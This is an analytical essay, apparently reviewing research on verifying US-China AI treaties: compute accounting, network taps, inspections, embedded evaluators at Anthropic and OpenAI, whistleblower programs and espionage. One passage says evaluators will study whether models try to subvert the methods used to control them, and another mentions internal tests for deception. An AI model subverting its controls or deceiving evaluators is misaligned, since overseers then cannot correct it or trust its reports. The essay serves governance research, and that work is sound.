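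At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a chip can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. At 40 percent efficiency, the declared run accounts for all 15.3 million chip-hours. But if the developer achieved 50 percent, the run needed only four-fifths of those chip-hours. The developer could have used the remaining fifth to perform about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other computation, more than half of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit. Inspectors could assume 50 percent to be safe, but then an honest developer who achieved 40 percent would seem to be hiding 3 million chip-hours.

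The RAND paper reports that efficiency can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. It suggests modeling each job more closely and comparing its detailed pattern of power use with the expected one, but it does not claim to solve the problem. It also gives no complete test for declarations that a developer has fabricated to pass the repeat runs.

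A network tap could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds, so it would have to discard most of what it copied or analyze it immediately. Tapping the fastest links, between individual chips, would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss some of the traffic. Encryption could make the data unreadable unless the operator shared the keys. The main difficulty is confirming from the captured data that a cluster ran only its declared job, which the authors call "an unsolved problem".

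Precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a related design, a secure processor fitted beside each chip. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then retrofit it. From both papers, external monitoring looks like the best answer to the legacy hardware problem, but neither presents a system that is ready to use. For now, external monitoring would suit an agreement that sets its limit well below the level its parties consider dangerous, and so can tolerate some unexplained computing.

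### Inspecting AI developers

An inspector who visits an AI developer could learn things that hardware measurements would miss. The inspections Wasil and colleagues describe would include interviews with key staff, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews. These could reveal an unlicensed training algorithm, or show whether the developer had carried out promised safety measures. The survey cites the IAEA's inspections as the closest precedent, but a developer can change or hide code much more quickly and easily than a country can move or conceal nuclear material. A country could also do the work in an organization it had not declared as an AI developer.

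In 2026 two American companies began giving outsiders a limited version of this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto what METR publishes.

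OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce taking part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team will study whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behavior such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

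These programs differ from treaty inspections because the companies chose to admit the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's decision partly because "no one was forcing" it. Neither arrangement gives any government, domestic or foreign, a right to demand access. The evaluators are also studying the risks of models that the companies have shown them, whereas a treaty inspector would have to consider that there might be undisclosed models.

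The programs do offer early evidence on whether outsiders can reach useful conclusions without exposing a company's secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material. A treaty inspector could likewise report whether a site complied while keeping the evidence confidential. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR. The United States and China would each find it hard to trust an inspector the other had chosen, and they could dispute a redacted finding as bitterly as the original suspicion.

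The RAND paper proposes handling the most sensitive checks inside a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines, so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control everything that left the building, and might let out only a pass or a fail, so a great deal of secret material could be checked while revealing very little. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for two rival states. Until someone does, countries will have to choose between showing inspectors more than they would like and accepting weaker assurance. Scher and Thiergart think that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology, which makes an early agreement possible but puts most of the burden on the countries with the most to hide, including those whose secrets are legal.

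### Verifying deployment and required tests

Wasil and colleagues leave required safety tests and forbidden uses of finished systems to future research, but they suggest that chips might one day need a license to run a model and could detect unauthorized code.

Some methods for checking training would also work for deployment. Inspectors could regenerate a random sample of a model's answers to check that the declared model had produced them. But this would require storing users' prompts, which are often private, and running the same model twice doesn't always give the same answer. A trained model can also do harm while running on far fewer chips than its training required, and power meters are too imprecise to detect a small deployment. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model inside one heavily secured data center and monitoring that site closely. This would protect the model from theft,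 but it would accomplish little if a government had already made a secret copy.

To verify a required test, inspectors must first know that they are testing the right model. They could compare its code and parameters with those in the deployed system, using protected areas of a chip that run only software both sides have approved. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack by a government.

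The test also has to measure the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses risks that arise earlier, while the company is using it internally, and that many risks depend on the company's own controls. If Apollo Research is right, a treaty that requires safety tests would need inspectors inside the developer during training, with at least as much access as Anthropic now grants voluntarily.

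## Whistleblowers and how the methods cover each other's gaps

An engineer on a forbidden training run knows things that satellites and electricity meters can't detect. Wasil and colleagues want governments to encourage such engineers, as well as contractors and local residents, to report suspicious activity. Governments would offer whistleblowers legal protection and job security, pay for information that proves true, and set up secure, anonymous reporting channels. They would also cooperate across borders to protect whistleblowers. A determined state could still stop its people from contacting inspectors, so the researchers propose that inspectors regularly interview staff in person.

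### How far the securities precedent carries over

The survey's precedent is the whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which dates from 2010. The program pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. Three whistleblowers exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three received a fifth of that, $83 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND paper, reports that the SEC awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Because each award is at most 30 percent of the penalties, those penalties must have totaled at least $2 billion.

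This is good evidence that money and protection can persuade people to reveal secrets a company wants to keep. But the program depends on the government being stronger than the company. The SEC can demand documents, impose the penalty that determines the reward, and act against an employer that retaliates. A state hiding its own project controls the police and the courts, and would probably treat a report to foreign inspectors as espionage. Another country would have to fund the reward, and the whistleblower might have to flee to collect it. The precedent therefore applies fairly well to a company hiding a training run from its own government, but poorly to a government's secret project.

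### Reaching people whom a state is watching

The RAND paper's main answer is to make contact with inspectors routine. Ordinary tools for secure communication don't protect someone who is on camera or whose computer the state has compromised. So the inspected country would agree to send relevant employees to a building the inspectors control at regular intervals. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, an official watching the door can't tell who reported something.

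An employee can help expose a violation without knowing that one occurred. Suppose a company declares that a team spent March training a small translation model. When inspectors visit, a member of the team could read the declaration and tell them whether it is accurate. RAND suggests using a guarded computer whose screen only the employee can see, which would keep the company's secrets from the inspectors and make it harder for the company to intimidate the employee. Large rewards also encourage false allegations, so inspectors would pay only for allegations they could confirm independently.

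Visits like these could help an honest country too. The United Nations describes whistleblower protections as a way for employees to "credibly attest" to their employers' claims. If hundreds of people had a safe chance to report a violation and none did, that would be some evidence that no violation had occurred.

The strength of that evidence depends on how many people would know. The published contributor lists for the models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 people. As an illustration with an invented figure, suppose that each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is

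1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 94 percent for 287 people but only 18 percent for 20. Wasil and colleagues list a smaller organization, along with secrecy, as a way to evade this method. A government would also pick people who were unlikely to talk, which would lower both figures.

Automation could shrink the teams further. The RAND paper suggests requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that behavior, but anyone who did could become a whistleblower. A secret data center also needs builders, maintenance staff and suppliers, so the number of people who know about it may stay well above the number of researchers.

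### Asylum in the 2025 draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a possible treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

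The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Scher and his coauthors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the limit could match one that used to need nine times as much computation. Chip activity logs can't record research ideas, so this ban would depend heavily on people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. States could also offer whistleblowers asylum and money.

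Asylum addresses the main gap in the securities precedent, because a researcher who escapes no longer needs the home state's protection. It does much less for someone who can't leave or whose family stays behind. The interview rules are weaker because they let the researcher's home state oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct, and an official in the room could frighten the researcher into silence. RAND's private visits would avoid this.

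The number of interviews looks manageable. By the draft's estimate, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview each of them once a year at a rate of 20 per working day. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences would take 280 interviews a day. According to the draft, a small project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware might still escape notice.

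### Whistleblower laws in 2026

Countries could protect AI whistleblowers before any treaty exists, but the United States has made little progress at the federal level. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no action since. The bill would protect employees who report a dangerous flaw to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Employees who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes extending protection to public disclosures when other channels have failed or when the danger is serious and imminent. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a subtitle on whistleblower protections.

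California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which passed in 2025 and protects some employees of leading developers who report catastrophic risks. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the act will affect AI governance around the world.

These measures mainly protect people who report a company to American authorities. A treaty would need to give people the more radical right to tell a foreign or international inspector that their own country is cheating. Some staff are willing to speak up where it is safe. IFP, a think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. But exposing a state secret would take far more courage than supporting a public appeal.

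### Espionage

A foreign government can get information without a whistleblower by bribing an official or intercepting messages. The survey covers these methods only in its appendix, under national intelligence services.

The RAND paper gives espionage a larger role, noting that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Governments already spy on each other, so a treaty wouldn't have to authorize anything new. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones, since the United States would want to catch China cheating, and vice versa. The weaker countries would still have to judge whether an accusation was true, and both powers might have reasons to exaggerate or stay silent.

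Wasil and colleagues suggest using satellite images to confirm intelligence reports. A secret source could reveal where to look, and a government could then publish a photograph without exposing the source.

### Whether the methods share the same gaps

The survey compares a combination of methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid part of one slice covers a hole in another. Its appendix lists the main weaknesses of each method and suggests other methods that could compensate for them. For example, customs records don't include chips that a country makes for itself, but factory inspections could account for them. A whistleblower may be mistaken or lying, but inspectors could check the claim on site. A whistleblower can also tell inspectors where to look.

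These two pairings are persuasive because the methods depend on different evidence. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that energy monitoring could find sites that satellites miss, but this is less persuasive because a data center that passes for some other heavy user of electricity might escape both methods. Spreading the computing over several small sites would also weaken both. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge each of these problems.

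An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that three methods each miss half of all violations. If their failures are independent, the share that escapes all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent.

Now suppose that each method misses half because half of all violators use a single concealment measure that defeats all three. The same half escapes every time, so the second and third methods add nothing. In an intermediate case, a fifth of violators use such a measure and each method still misses half of violations overall. Each must then miss 37.5 percent of the remaining violations, and the share that escapes is

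0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³ ≈ 24 percent.

A state would use the best concealment it knew of, so a combination of methods is only as good as its performance against that concealment. Wasil and colleagues do not estimate detection rates for single methods or for combinations. Their argument is a good reason to use several methods, but it is not enough to establish that the ten together would provide reliable warning.

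Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If three independent methods each wrongly implicate an honest country 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so about 14 percent of the time. RAND recommends responding to an alarm first with a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those in arms control. If doubts remained, inspectors would examine the site, organization or employees more closely.

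### What later reports concluded

Scher and Thiergart, writing three months after the survey appeared, would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to detect, that developers are learning to train one model across many sites, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Their approach therefore depends more on factory inspections and chip tracking than on remote sensing. Like Wasil et al., they expect whistleblowers and interviews to be useful. They say most other methods need years of research, so an early agreement would have to rely heavily on physical access.

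RAND's 2025 paper divides verification into six layers. One relies on security features in the chips and two on external monitoring devices. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The paper argues that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. It predicts that the layers that depend on people will be available soonest, which is consistent with the survey's judgment that whistleblower programs need the least research.

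RAND disagrees with the survey most clearly about satellite images. Wasil and colleagues rank remote sensing among their most ready methods and consider national technical means a valuable starting point. RAND lists satellite images among 15 supplements that it considers either too limited in scope or too easy to evade, even when done well. The two views are compatible, because a method can be ready to use and still fail against a careful adversary, but RAND's is the better guide to a state determined to hide. RAND still sees some value in satellites, because hiding a site from them may require specialist contractors, whose staff could report it.

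The last three layers seem less independent than RAND suggests when it calls its layers "largely independent". A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies for the same reason. Intercepted messages or hacked computers might still expose the team, so these layers don't all fail together, but they provide less protection than three independent methods would.

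*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic. It finds that countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Existing hardware would be enough for some of these agreements, while others would need major investment. The report predicts that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years. This timeline is hard to compare directly with the survey, which says only that some hardware features may take several years to develop.

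The newest of these reports is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers convened by the Safe AI Forum. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They begin one step earlier than the survey, by asking how to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. They also ask how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. The survey says little about this second question, though the answer could decide whether either side accepts the other's equipment. They agree that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

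### Testing, institutions and enforcement

Wasil and colleagues propose adversarial exercises in which one team devises a way to hide a violation, another works out how to detect it, and the first tries again. RAND did some of this on paper by looking for ways around each of its layers, and it outlined a plausible defense against every one it found. But the same researchers chose both the attacks and the defenses, and they list testing by outsiders as future work. The survey gives no detection rates, and nobody can supply them until that testing is done.

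The survey also raises the questions of what powers an international agency should have and how it should make decisions. In separate case studies of security agreements, Wasil and colleagues found that such agencies can attract members by sharing benefits. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, so an AI agency might share safe AI applications. The researchers also stress the need for technical experts who can keep up with rapid change, but they leave the agency's core powers to future work.

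Under the 2025 draft treaty, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement with help from a technical body. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could respond quickly and would reflect which countries hold power. But in the most important cases, the suspected country would sit on the council judging it. That may be why the draft supports independent verification by both countries instead of leaving all verification to a joint agency.

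Under the draft, enforcement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and countries can escalate to disrupting a dangerous project. RAND is wary of verification technology that could also be used for enforcement, and suggests that several parties should have to approve any such use. Neither provides a detailed scale of responses to match the survey's principle of proportionate punishment.

### What the United States and China have agreed

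In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

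Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China. IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. So far the two countries have announced ways to talk about AI, but no limit on training or data centers that inspectors could verify.
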